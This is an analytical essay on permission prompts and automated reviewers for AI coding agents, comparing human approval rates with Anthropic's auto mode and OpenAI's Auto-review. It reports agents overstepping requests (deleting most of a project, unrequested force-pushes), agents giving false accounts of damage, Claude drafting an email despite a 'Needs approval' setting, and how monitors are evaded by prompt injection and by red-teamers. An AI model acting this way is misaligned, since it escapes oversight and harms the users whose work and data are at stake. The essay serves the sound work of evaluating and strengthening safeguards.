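Both experiments took place in artificial settings. Evidence about developers at work comes mainly from surveys. Wu and colleagues, based mostly at North Carolina State University, ran the most detailed one in August and September 2026. Of their 203 respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

The survey gives little evidence that people who approve actions without looking closely are simply careless. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. With about a hundred people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but careful code review clearly doesn't guarantee careful answers to prompts.

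Wu and colleagues suggest a reason. Developers can read generated code, and reread it, after the agent has finished. But they have to answer a permission prompt in the middle of a task, by predicting the effects of something that hasn't happened yet. Those effects may never show up in the code, for instance if the command reads a file of passwords.

Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because some developers are more immersed in agents, so they hear more news about them and also give them more freedom. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational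 harm, also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

The most common safeguard among the same surveyed developers was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which 63% did. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents had done, so a developer who approves a harmful command without checking it will often have no record that would reveal it later.

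The one encouraging habit was inspecting diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file. Developers who did this were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or personal data, and changes to production settings without close review. They may just be more careful people, but Wu and colleagues think diffs could help by giving developers something concrete to check.

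The survey has limits. Approving without close review isn't always a mistake, since a developer may know from experience that a command is safe. Respondents also had to remember and admit to their habits. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, mostly for being finished too quickly, which may have removed some genuine respondents who were in a hurry. If so, the survey would understate the problem, because people who rush through a survey probably also rush through permission prompts.

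Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. No more than 36% of respondents said they often approved any given type of action without close review. If only those kinds of respondents had approved the planted command, the testers would have caught roughly two-thirds of the commands or more, not 13.6%.

Salerno and colleagues found people equally careful in interviews and surveys. One interviewee described an agent, working in a confined environment, that asked to delete the C drive. He said he questions requests like that and, if the deletion is justified, prefers to do it himself. In the survey, 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant an agent administrator access, and 23.4% said they would never let it delete anything.

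Several explanations could reconcile this with a catch rate of 13.6%. Some people overstate their care. Others may be careful at work but not in a paid test. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they skim requests, and about a quarter said they focus on the command or title, which may be enough to recognise a familiar danger but not an unfamiliar one. People can also more easily remember refusing to delete the C drive than approving a dangerous request, because they may never have noticed that the request was dangerous.

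Better evidence would have to come from real work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the person overseeing the agent catches them. A vendor could do this with permission prompts by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. Developers who had agreed to take part would keep working in their own projects, believing that their colleagues' branches were at risk. Each would see a number of planted commands over several months, which would show whether a few people are consistently careful or everyone's attention varies. If the vendor also placed the commands at random, the results would distinguish people who tire from people who were never reading the prompts.

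The planted prompts would have to stay rare. If one prompt in 20 were a test, developers would soon start looking out for tests, and the measured catch rate would be higher than the rate for real dangers. The extra attention might also make the developers safer.

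## Whether automated reviewers do better than the people they replace

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Many real accidents start with a command that would be fine if the user had wanted it, so the reviewer has to work out whether the user wanted it.

### How the reviewers decide

Many of Claude's actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. Claude can read and search files, do whatever the user's narrower allow rules permit, and edit files inside the project. Anthropic exempts those edits because developers can check them later with version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

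When the developer asks Claude to "clean up old branches", the command to delete them from the server goes to the classifier. The classifier receives what the user wrote and the commands Claude has issued, but not Claude's explanations or the commands' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't argue for a bad command, and removes the output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried leaving both in, the classifier got worse at spotting overreach.

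The classifier sometimes lacks necessary information. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude looks up the job's name in a list, the classifier receives the name but not the list, so it can't distinguish a name Claude found from one Claude made up.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks for a clean-up and Claude tries to delete a batch of branches from a shared server, the classifier should block the command because the request didn't authorise that deletion. Claude then receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block, and might delete only the local branches instead.

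The developer can also overrule the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can approve the blocked action from a list, or allow it in a message to Claude if the message is specific enough. For instance, "You can force-push" doesn't permit Claude to overwrite a branch's history on the server, because it doesn't name the branch. After repeated blocks, the ordinary prompts come back until the developer approves the action.

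Fixed rules settle some cases without the classifier. Users can write "ask" rules that always produce a prompt for certain commands, even in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier could still approve or block commands that delete an entire disk or home folder in September. By November, the classifier no longer reviewed such commands by default, and auto mode couldn't approve them.

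Codex's Auto-review checks only requests to go outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the network, writing outside the permitted folders or opening a new website. Deleting branches from a server normally requires the network, so Auto-review would check that request, but it wouldn't check the deletion of unsaved work inside a permitted folder.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its own. The reviewer is a Codex agent, and its input usually includes command output and Codex's messages to the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The extra information should help in cases like the cancelled job, but an attacker may have written some of it. If Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, which Auto-review then reviews again and can still refuse.

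### The vendors' own error rates

Anthropic published auto mode's results in March 2026, and OpenAI published Auto-review's in April. The table shows OpenAI's catch rates as miss rates to match how Anthropic reported its results.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | Real overreach | 52 | 17% missed |
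| Auto mode | Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overreach | Not given | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection | Not given | 0.7% missed |
| Auto-review | MonitoringBench, hard version | Not given | 3.9% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real occasions when Claude went beyond what someone had asked. But it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

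That range doesn't include the uncertainty from how Anthropic chose the cases, which came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it. Overreach that neither caught was left out, and it may be harder for a model to notice too. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier and choose its input, and a system often does somewhat better on cases its designers have worked with than on new ones. The set also can't show how people compare with the classifier, because employees had caught some of the cases themselves.

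Anthropic could have lowered the miss rate by accepting more interruptions. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach and 1.8% of the data theft, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. If one action in 10,000 is overreach, the slower second stage prevents about 7,800 false alarms for each extra case of overreach it lets through. That trade-off is probably worthwhile, because people readily turn off protection that keeps interrupting them.

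In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, and someone who approved one action hasn't approved every similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user is better placed to avoid this mistake, because they know best what they meant.

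Block counts from real use are hard to interpret without knowing which blocks were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful there. But if a typical session sends 25 harmless actions to the classifier, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself produce a block in about 9.5% of sessions, so nearly all the blocks at Gusto could have been mistakes.

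Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than under manual approval. The sandbox is present in both cases, so the reduction comes from the change of reviewer. They don't compare Auto-review's catch rate with a person's.

Auto-review's miss rates look better than auto mode's, but the two companies tested different cases, and OpenAI's cases of overreach were synthetic. Some of OpenAI's figures also depend on what it counted. The 0.7% miss rate covers only prompt injections (instructions planted in material the agent reads) meant to make the agent run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the miss rate is 9.8%, although OpenAI considers most of the missed cases not serious enough to block. On MonitoringBench, a set of agent sessions for testing automated monitors,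 OpenAI counted a success if the reviewer would have rejected any action in the session, which is easier than stopping the harmful action itself.

### Ambiguous permission

The vendors' tests contain few cases where a sensible reviewer might be unsure what the user had allowed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks. The goal was clear, but the request didn't specify how much the agent could change or how risky the change could be. The paper compared auto mode's decision on each of 253 actions with the correct one.

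Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. But on the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks its decisions barely distinguished between them.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't claim that the figures conflict. Their result doesn't mean that auto mode misses 81% of dangerous actions in ordinary use. They tested the version available by early April, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since switched the classifier to Sonnet 5 by default and given it more context, such as whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

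The file edits matter for the comparison with people because Manual mode would have shown them to the user. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used only commands, so its 89% doesn't account for the project edits that auto mode lets through. Version control makes many of these edits easy to undo, but an edit to a file that controls live infrastructure may take effect before anyone looks at it.

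Models can judge permission well when someone has written it down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three security experts labelled 50 scenarios. Each placed one operation in four contexts, two where it was allowed and two where it was forbidden. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee had authority to make it and forbidden after the company withdrew that authority. Of the eight reviewer set-ups tested, two got all 160 test cases right, while another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Neither auto mode nor Auto-review was among the eight.

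The scenarios were easier than those in Ji and colleagues' tests in one important way, because the reviewer was given the relevant policy and evidence. A developer who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" has usually not written a policy for the reviewer to apply.

Jing and colleagues also show why a catch rate can mislead. One small model, asked to give its reasons in a set format, failed to return a usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The system blocked the operation each time, so a test that counted only blocked dangerous operations would have counted many of these failures as catches. Claude Code likewise denies an action when the server reviewing it returns no verdict. This precaution is sensible, but it is another reason to measure missed dangerous actions and blocked harmless ones on the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands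 in the experiment where it caught 89% of the dangerous ones.

On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access rules, the best single automated reviewer wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree removed the one wrong approval but refused 171 more legitimate requests.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Two outside groups have tested auto mode against attacks at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the results, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

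The unseen attacks are the better test, since Anthropic could have fixed the others one by one. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on this set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the changes also made false alarms more common.

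Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates of its own. It describes the work as a pilot and lists problems that developers of such reviewers still have to solve, including what it means for a user to authorise an action and how much information the reviewer should receive. Apollo Research sells a monitoring product for AI agents and was advertising for more developers to test it, so it has some commercial interest in the field, though its list is unflattering to the reviewer it tested.

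The other group, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, running each one ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex under Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded.

Those results show little about auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to catch. The test is more informative about Auto-review, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Auto-review cut that rate by more than two-thirds, though OpenAI released a new version of it soon afterwards.

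Repeating each scenario ten times also makes the test look larger than it is. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, no successes could still be compatible with about 4% of attacks working. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack from outside the sample. In late August, a researcher named Rehberger reported getting past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of the five attempts he made in each configuration. He warned against treating results from so few attempts as a general success rate.

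### Harm in flagged sessions

Tests like these measure how a reviewer handles dangerous actions that someone supplies. The main evidence on harm in practice is Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious unrequested harm. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, and Anthropic also found a gap between the two modes at every other severity level it tested. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The comparison covers only accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data.

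But Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Since 6.3% is about 2.6 times 2.4%, auto mode would have more harm per session if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. For example, with made-up flagging rates:

| | Manual | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 (1%) | 3,000 (3%) |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

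There is no evidence that the flagging rates differ this much, but they could. If a blocked action can get a session flagged, auto mode will produce flagged sessions where the classifier prevented the harm or there was never any danger. These sessions would lower the 2.4% without making anyone safer. Auto mode sessions may also be longer, which would give an agent more time to trigger a flag.

Longer sessions may also get more work done. If an auto mode session does three times as much work and causes the same amount of harm, it causes a third as much harm per task. A company with a fixed amount of work to do should care about harm per task, which the published figures don't give either.

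Another problem is that users chose their mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for "sensitive work", and the Gusto engineer turns auto mode off when he changes production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level accidents simply because more of them involve production. The bias could instead favor manual mode if people give auto mode larger and riskier jobs.

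Manual mode applies broad allow rules, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody was asked to approve. That harm would not be evidence against the people answering prompts. It would still be a reason to prefer auto mode, which sets such rules aside, but a vendor could also fix the problem by refusing to save broad allow rules.

The grading may favour auto mode if the grading model shares the classifier's typical mistake, which is to treat a message as giving permission when it doesn't. The grading model would then record the resulting harm as something the user asked for, and the 2.4% would exclude it. Anthropic doesn't say which model did the grading or whether people checked a sample of its decisions.

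The number of sessions is missing too. If each mode had 100 flagged sessions, the difference would be about six harmful sessions against two, which chance could easily explain, but with 1,000 in each it would be far too large to be chance.

Anthropic could settle most of this by assigning new users to a mode at random, sampling from all their sessions instead of only those its systems flag, and having people grade the harm without knowing which mode was on. Until it does, the comparison is mild evidence that auto mode isn't causing many accidents, and weak evidence that it causes fewer than Manual mode.

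### Careful users and typical ones

In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and in August it claimed that auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user. Both can be true, because switching to auto mode adds protection for users who catch a smaller share of dangerous requests than its classifier does and reduces it for those who catch more.

An automated reviewer can catch more dangerous requests than the average user but fewer than the most careful users. Suppose one user in ten catches 95% of dangerous requests and the others catch 4.5%. Together they average about 13.6%, the same as Anthropic's testers. A reviewer that catches 83% would stop six times as many dangerous requests overall, but for the careful tenth, the share that gets through would rise from 5% to 17%. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether such a group exists.

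If it does exist, the change of default probably moved some of these people to auto mode by accident. They had no need to save a preference for Manual mode when new sessions already started in it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first terminal session to start in auto mode by default shows a one-time notice, and pressing Shift+Tab returns the session to Manual. Careful users are probably the most likely to read the notice, but someone who misses it could think for a while that the lack of prompts means Claude hasn't done anything that needs approval.

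A person may also be better than the classifier at one kind of request and worse at another. Auto mode did much better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands, but it caught only 19% on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. That is slightly better than the testers' 13.6% and much worse than the 59.6% in Yan's experiment, though both of those figures come from different requests. Finding out who does better would require giving the same ambiguous requests to auto mode and to the developers who set the tasks, since they know what they meant. Anthropic didn't base its claim about typical users on such a test.

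Anthropic has also relaxed its advice on where to run auto mode. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported at the March launch that the company still recommended running Claude Code in a sandbox. By September, Anthropic's documentation listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", while noting that a sandbox or container adds another layer of defence. Improvements since March may partly justify the change.

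### Why production changes are different

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves. One reason is that a missed dangerous command can be expensive. Suppose one production command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost $100,000 on average. An automated reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous commands leaves an expected loss of $17 per command reviewed. A careful person who misses 5% would reduce that to $5, and spending a minute on each command would cost about $1.67 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier.

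Auto mode blocks production deployments and database migrations by default, but a user who wants one will usually ask for it explicitly, which weakens the classifier's best reason to block it. The main danger may then be a mistake in the work itself, such as a migration that deletes the wrong column. Anthropic designed the classifier to catch some honest mistakes, but a developer who knows the database is more likely to spot this one.

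The advice to switch to Manual mode works only if people read the prompts. In Manual mode the person replaces the classifier, so it can't stop the commands they miss. If they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous production commands, the expected loss in the example would rise from $17 to about $86 per command. A developer who switches to Manual mode for a migration and then approves the prompts without reading them would be better off staying in auto mode.

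## Whether better prompts would earn more attention

People who hold the third position in the dispute agree that users approve nearly everything, but they blame the prompts. They say that there are too many, that most concern harmless actions, and that the wording often doesn't reveal what a command will do. A developer who approves migration prompts without reading them might read better ones, so they see a 97% approval rate as a reason to change the prompts and keep asking for permission.

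Wang and colleagues defend the position most directly. They accept that requiring a person's approval can't scale in its present form, but argue that bad human participation should be improved. If they are right, the same people should catch more dangerous requests when an agent asks less often and describes the consequences. A lower approval rate wouldn't be enough to confirm this, because the claim is about the share of dangerous requests people catch.

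### 290 reports of agents misusing files

The best evidence that wording matters comes from accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, about 70% of them from GitHub issues. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

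Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. Six reports fall into both groups.

Clearer wording wouldn't have helped most of the 80, because people who have turned prompts off don't see them. A redesign would have to make prompts tolerable enough that people leave them on. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. An option to lift the protection for those files alone might have prevented this.

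The other group of 31 is better evidence for rewording, but it is only about 11% of the reports. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168, and failures in the software around it contributed to 218. These numbers can't show how often bad wording causes accidents, because people rarely file a bug report when a prompt leads them to refuse a deletion. People who approved something carelessly may also leave that out of their reports.

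### Rewriting one prompt

One of the 31 reports involved a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. Many Python projects have an installation script with this name, so the request looks routine. But approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which might install a package, overwrite the user's settings, or read a private key and send it to a stranger. A developer can't tell from the command what the script does, so paying more attention would help only if it led them to open the script.

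Longer commands can be just as unhelpful. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file, it requested permission to run a shell script full of error checks. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have allowed that command to edit any file in place.

A better prompt would state the effect of the action, its scope, and whether the user can undo it. Suppose that `setup.py` resets two settings files and also tries to read the user's private key. The prompt could say much more if the software tried the script safely first:

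| | Before the script runs | After a trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Runs a script from this project. Its effects are unknown. | Replaces `config.json` and `.env` with default settings. Also tried to read your private SSH key, which was blocked. |
| Scope | Any file you can change, and any website | Two files in this project, and one key outside it |
| Can you undo it? | Perhaps not. Nobody can recall data once it has been sent. | Yes. Your original files stay in place until you accept the changes. |

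The first version is accurate, but nearly the same text would appear before every unfamiliar script, and people would soon stop reading it. The second version gives the developer something specific to object to.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that makes such trial runs possible. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command it lists what changed, and the agent can go back to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also pause a command that tries to open a protected file and ask the user about that file. The user's answer can then apply to any later command that tries to open the same file.

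In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, including one in which a deployment script deleted the project's source folder. The original files were still safe, but only a user who read the list of changes would have caught the problem.

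It is unknown whether users would read the list of changes, since no people took part in the tests. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, while a real session might change hundreds of files, and people could accept a long list as carelessly as they accept a prompt. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of times Claude Code needed an answer from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, but a program answered "allow" every time. Codex, using its sandbox, also averaged 0.4.

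The prompt's description of effects also has to come from a reliable source. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing were wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. An agent that doesn't realise what it has done can't describe it accurately, so the list of effects should come from software that monitors the files.

A trial run on the developer's machine wouldn't help with the request to clean up old branches, because the deletion happens on a server. The command itself might show only a pattern for matching names, but the software could look up the matching branches before asking for permission. The prompt "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, including nine last changed by other people" would alert a developer who had meant only the local ones.

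### What makes developers look closer

The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests people would use this information. Fewer than half of respondents claimed to read requests carefully, but about three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The command `python3 setup.py` can do all three without looking risky.

Respondents also cared about scope, with 81.3% more likely to approve a request that clearly limited what the agent could reach and 67.3% less likely to approve one that didn't fit the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how, with stronger warnings when they can't.

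Adding information to prompts has limits, though. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. More than half wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done. A log can be long because people consult it when they have a question, but a prompt interrupts them, so it should contain only what they need for the decision.

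A tool could reduce prompts by learning from a user's past answers, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests again and again. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. If a tool learned from those answers, it could turn a few hurried approvals into a permanent rule, and later dangerous requests might never reach the user.

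Accurately predicting users' decisions wouldn't solve this. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and suggest using such predictions to draft rules for people to check. But a program that always predicted "yes" would be correct on 97% of Claude Code's prompts and would never stop a dangerous action. The tool's designers would need to know which approvals users still stood by after seeing the consequences.

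### How browser warnings improved

Makers of web browsers had a similar argument in the early 2010s, when many security experts believed that people ignored warnings whatever the warnings said. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. They measured the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that people dismissed in order to continue to the site:

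| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify a secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People usually turned back from the first two kinds of warning, which were almost always correct. They continued more often past SSL warnings, which can appear just because a site's owner has set something up wrongly. Wang and colleagues claim that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings, but they cite a study of professional security analysts, and the measured rates for SSL warnings were well below 90%.

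Part of the 37-point gap between the browsers' SSL rates came from what each browser counted, so the gap is weaker evidence for good design than it looks. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome showed its warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site and proceeds to a second one nine times. The same behaviour would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

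*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, separated the effect of design from these other causes by randomly assigning Chrome users to different warnings. A copy of Firefox's warning reduced click-through from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for an extra confirmation box in the real Firefox, the researchers estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers.

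Some popular ideas made little difference. Adding a picture of a policeman didn't help, and 98% of people who clicked once to get past the copied warning also made the second click it required. Adding "Are you sure?" to a permission prompt probably wouldn't help much either.

Google later redesigned the Chrome warning, using visual cues to promote the safe choice and play down the unsafe one. According to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, but the designers failed to make the warning easier to understand. Felt, who worked on the redesign, concluded in her slides that "opinionated design works where text fails".

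This casts doubt on the idea that clearer wording will fix permission prompts. The browser designers succeeded by steering people towards "no". A user who turns back from a suspicious site usually loses little, but a developer who refuses a harmless command holds up their own work. Suppose one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a design that people don't understand raises the refusal rate by 25 percentage points for dangerous and harmless requests alike. Users would then refuse 999 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous one. Steering people towards refusal makes sense only for requests that are already likely to be dangerous.

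Developers may also be harder to persuade than the general public. Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux clicked through warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to continue. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's malware warnings.

### What each design asks of the user

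There are four main proposals for better prompts, and each puts the work at a different point:

| Design | What the user has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about irreversible actions | Judge a few serious requests as they arise | The software wrongly treats an action as reversible |
| Ask for approval of a plan | Think through the approach before work starts | The plan leaves out the harmful detail |
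| Let users write standing rules | Predict what the agent will need | The rules are too broad, or the agent ignores them |
| Show a preview of the effects | Check the changes before accepting them | The list is too long to read properly |

Asking only about irreversible actions demands the least attention from users, but it is hard to decide which actions count. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how reversible the harm was, 40% of it was permanent, 31% was easy to reverse, and 29% took substantial effort to reverse. A strict rule would let actions in that last group run without asking, although many users would want a say. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the user's habits, since a developer can easily restore a deleted file if they recently saved a version in Git.

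Users see plans at a better time, when they are already thinking about the task, and they send back 39% of those that Claude proposes. But "run the setup script" is as vague in a plan as in a prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest having a model look for ambiguities and ask about them before work begins. For the developer with old branches, one early question about whether to include the server could make the later prompt unnecessary.

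Agents could also ask for confirmation partway through a task, since an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which 48 participants preferred this to a single check at the end, but the preference doesn't show that people catch more mistakes this way.

Standing rules spare the user from repeating the same answer, but the user has to anticipate what the agent might do. Participants in Yan's experiment stopped less overreach by writing rules than by judging every action. Many users also write their rules as ordinary instructions, in files such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, and the agent may not follow them. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent failed to follow an instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from, usually because the software had shortened the record of a long session.

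A rule that other software enforces, such as one that blocks every attempt to open a password file, works even if it is no longer in the agent's memory. Such rules are harder to write, though, and help from a model is still unreliable. Wang and colleagues report that one tool for generating them missed nearly 30% of the necessary restrictions.

With a preview, the user judges results, which is easier than predicting them from a command. But the preview comes when the user most wants to finish. YoloFS previews changed files and asks immediately about protected ones, which seems better than relying on either method alone. For actions outside the user's computer, such as sending an email, the software would still have to ask first.

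### What products offer

Of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed in April 2026, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach and 14 let them write policies. But permissions tend to accumulate, because a user can widen the agent's access with one click on "always allow", while only two of the products offered any way to narrow it again. None adjusted how often it prompted users according to the risk of each action. A research system that did so stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2% of its usefulness.

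For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June, including Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork and Codex. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model they could barely see or control. Codex let users turn automated review on or off, but only for every tool in the session at once, so they couldn't have a model review web searches and still get a prompt before each email.

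In Claude's chatbot, each tool could be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from the user's request. No setting made Claude always ask. In Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. Both companies may have changed these products since.

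Such behaviour would undermine even a well-designed prompt. If an agent promises to ask about emails, users who see no prompt will reasonably assume it hasn't accessed any. The fewer prompts a product shows, the more its users rely on that assumption. Research prototypes aren't much better at letting people change their minds, since only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly allowed users to alter or revoke a permission later.

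### Who sorts the requests

If an agent asks only about risky actions, something has to decide which actions are risky, and that reviewer can also be wrong. Fixed rules often check the command rather than its effect, so they can fail to catch an agent deleting a folder with Python. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of failure in 52 reports, even though some products have more than a hundred built-in rules. A model can take the user's request into account, but it also makes mistakes.

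The user never sees a dangerous request that the sorter mistakes for a harmless one, so the remaining prompts have to work better to make up for it. Suppose a model decides what to ask about and misses 17% of dangerous actions, the rate at which auto mode missed real overreach. The user then sees the other 83%:

| Share of the requests they see that users catch | Share of all dangerous requests stopped |
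|---|---|
| 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did overall | 11% |
| 17%, as testers did early in a session | 14% |
| 59.6%, as Yan's participants did | 49% |

If attention didn't improve, this design would stop fewer dangerous requests than asking about everything. Users would have to catch at least 16.4% of the dangerous requests they saw to match the testers' original 13.6%. If fewer and clearer prompts helped them catch as large a share as Yan's participants did, the design would stop more than three times as many.

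Vendors can reasonably reply that if the model can pick out 83% of dangerous actions, a product could block every action the model flags and stop far more dangerous ones than any of these users would. The main reason to ask the user would then be to let them approve harmless actions that the model flagged by mistake, and a prompt that explains the likely damage would help them decide.

Fewer prompts may not restore attention. When a model cut the requests in Yan's experiment from 18 to ten, participants did not block more overreach. People can also get used to new wording. If a product labels five requests a day "cannot be undone" and all of them turn out fine, people will probably learn to click through the label too.

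A larger version of Anthropic's experiment could test wording and frequency separately. Half the testers would see commands and half would see descriptions of their effects. Within each half, the vendor would randomly assign people to get either the usual number of prompts or far fewer. With about 1,050 people in total, comparing the two wordings would usually detect a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%. The vendor would also need to include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as permanently deleting a temporary folder, because otherwise a prompt that frightened people into refusing would look like a success.
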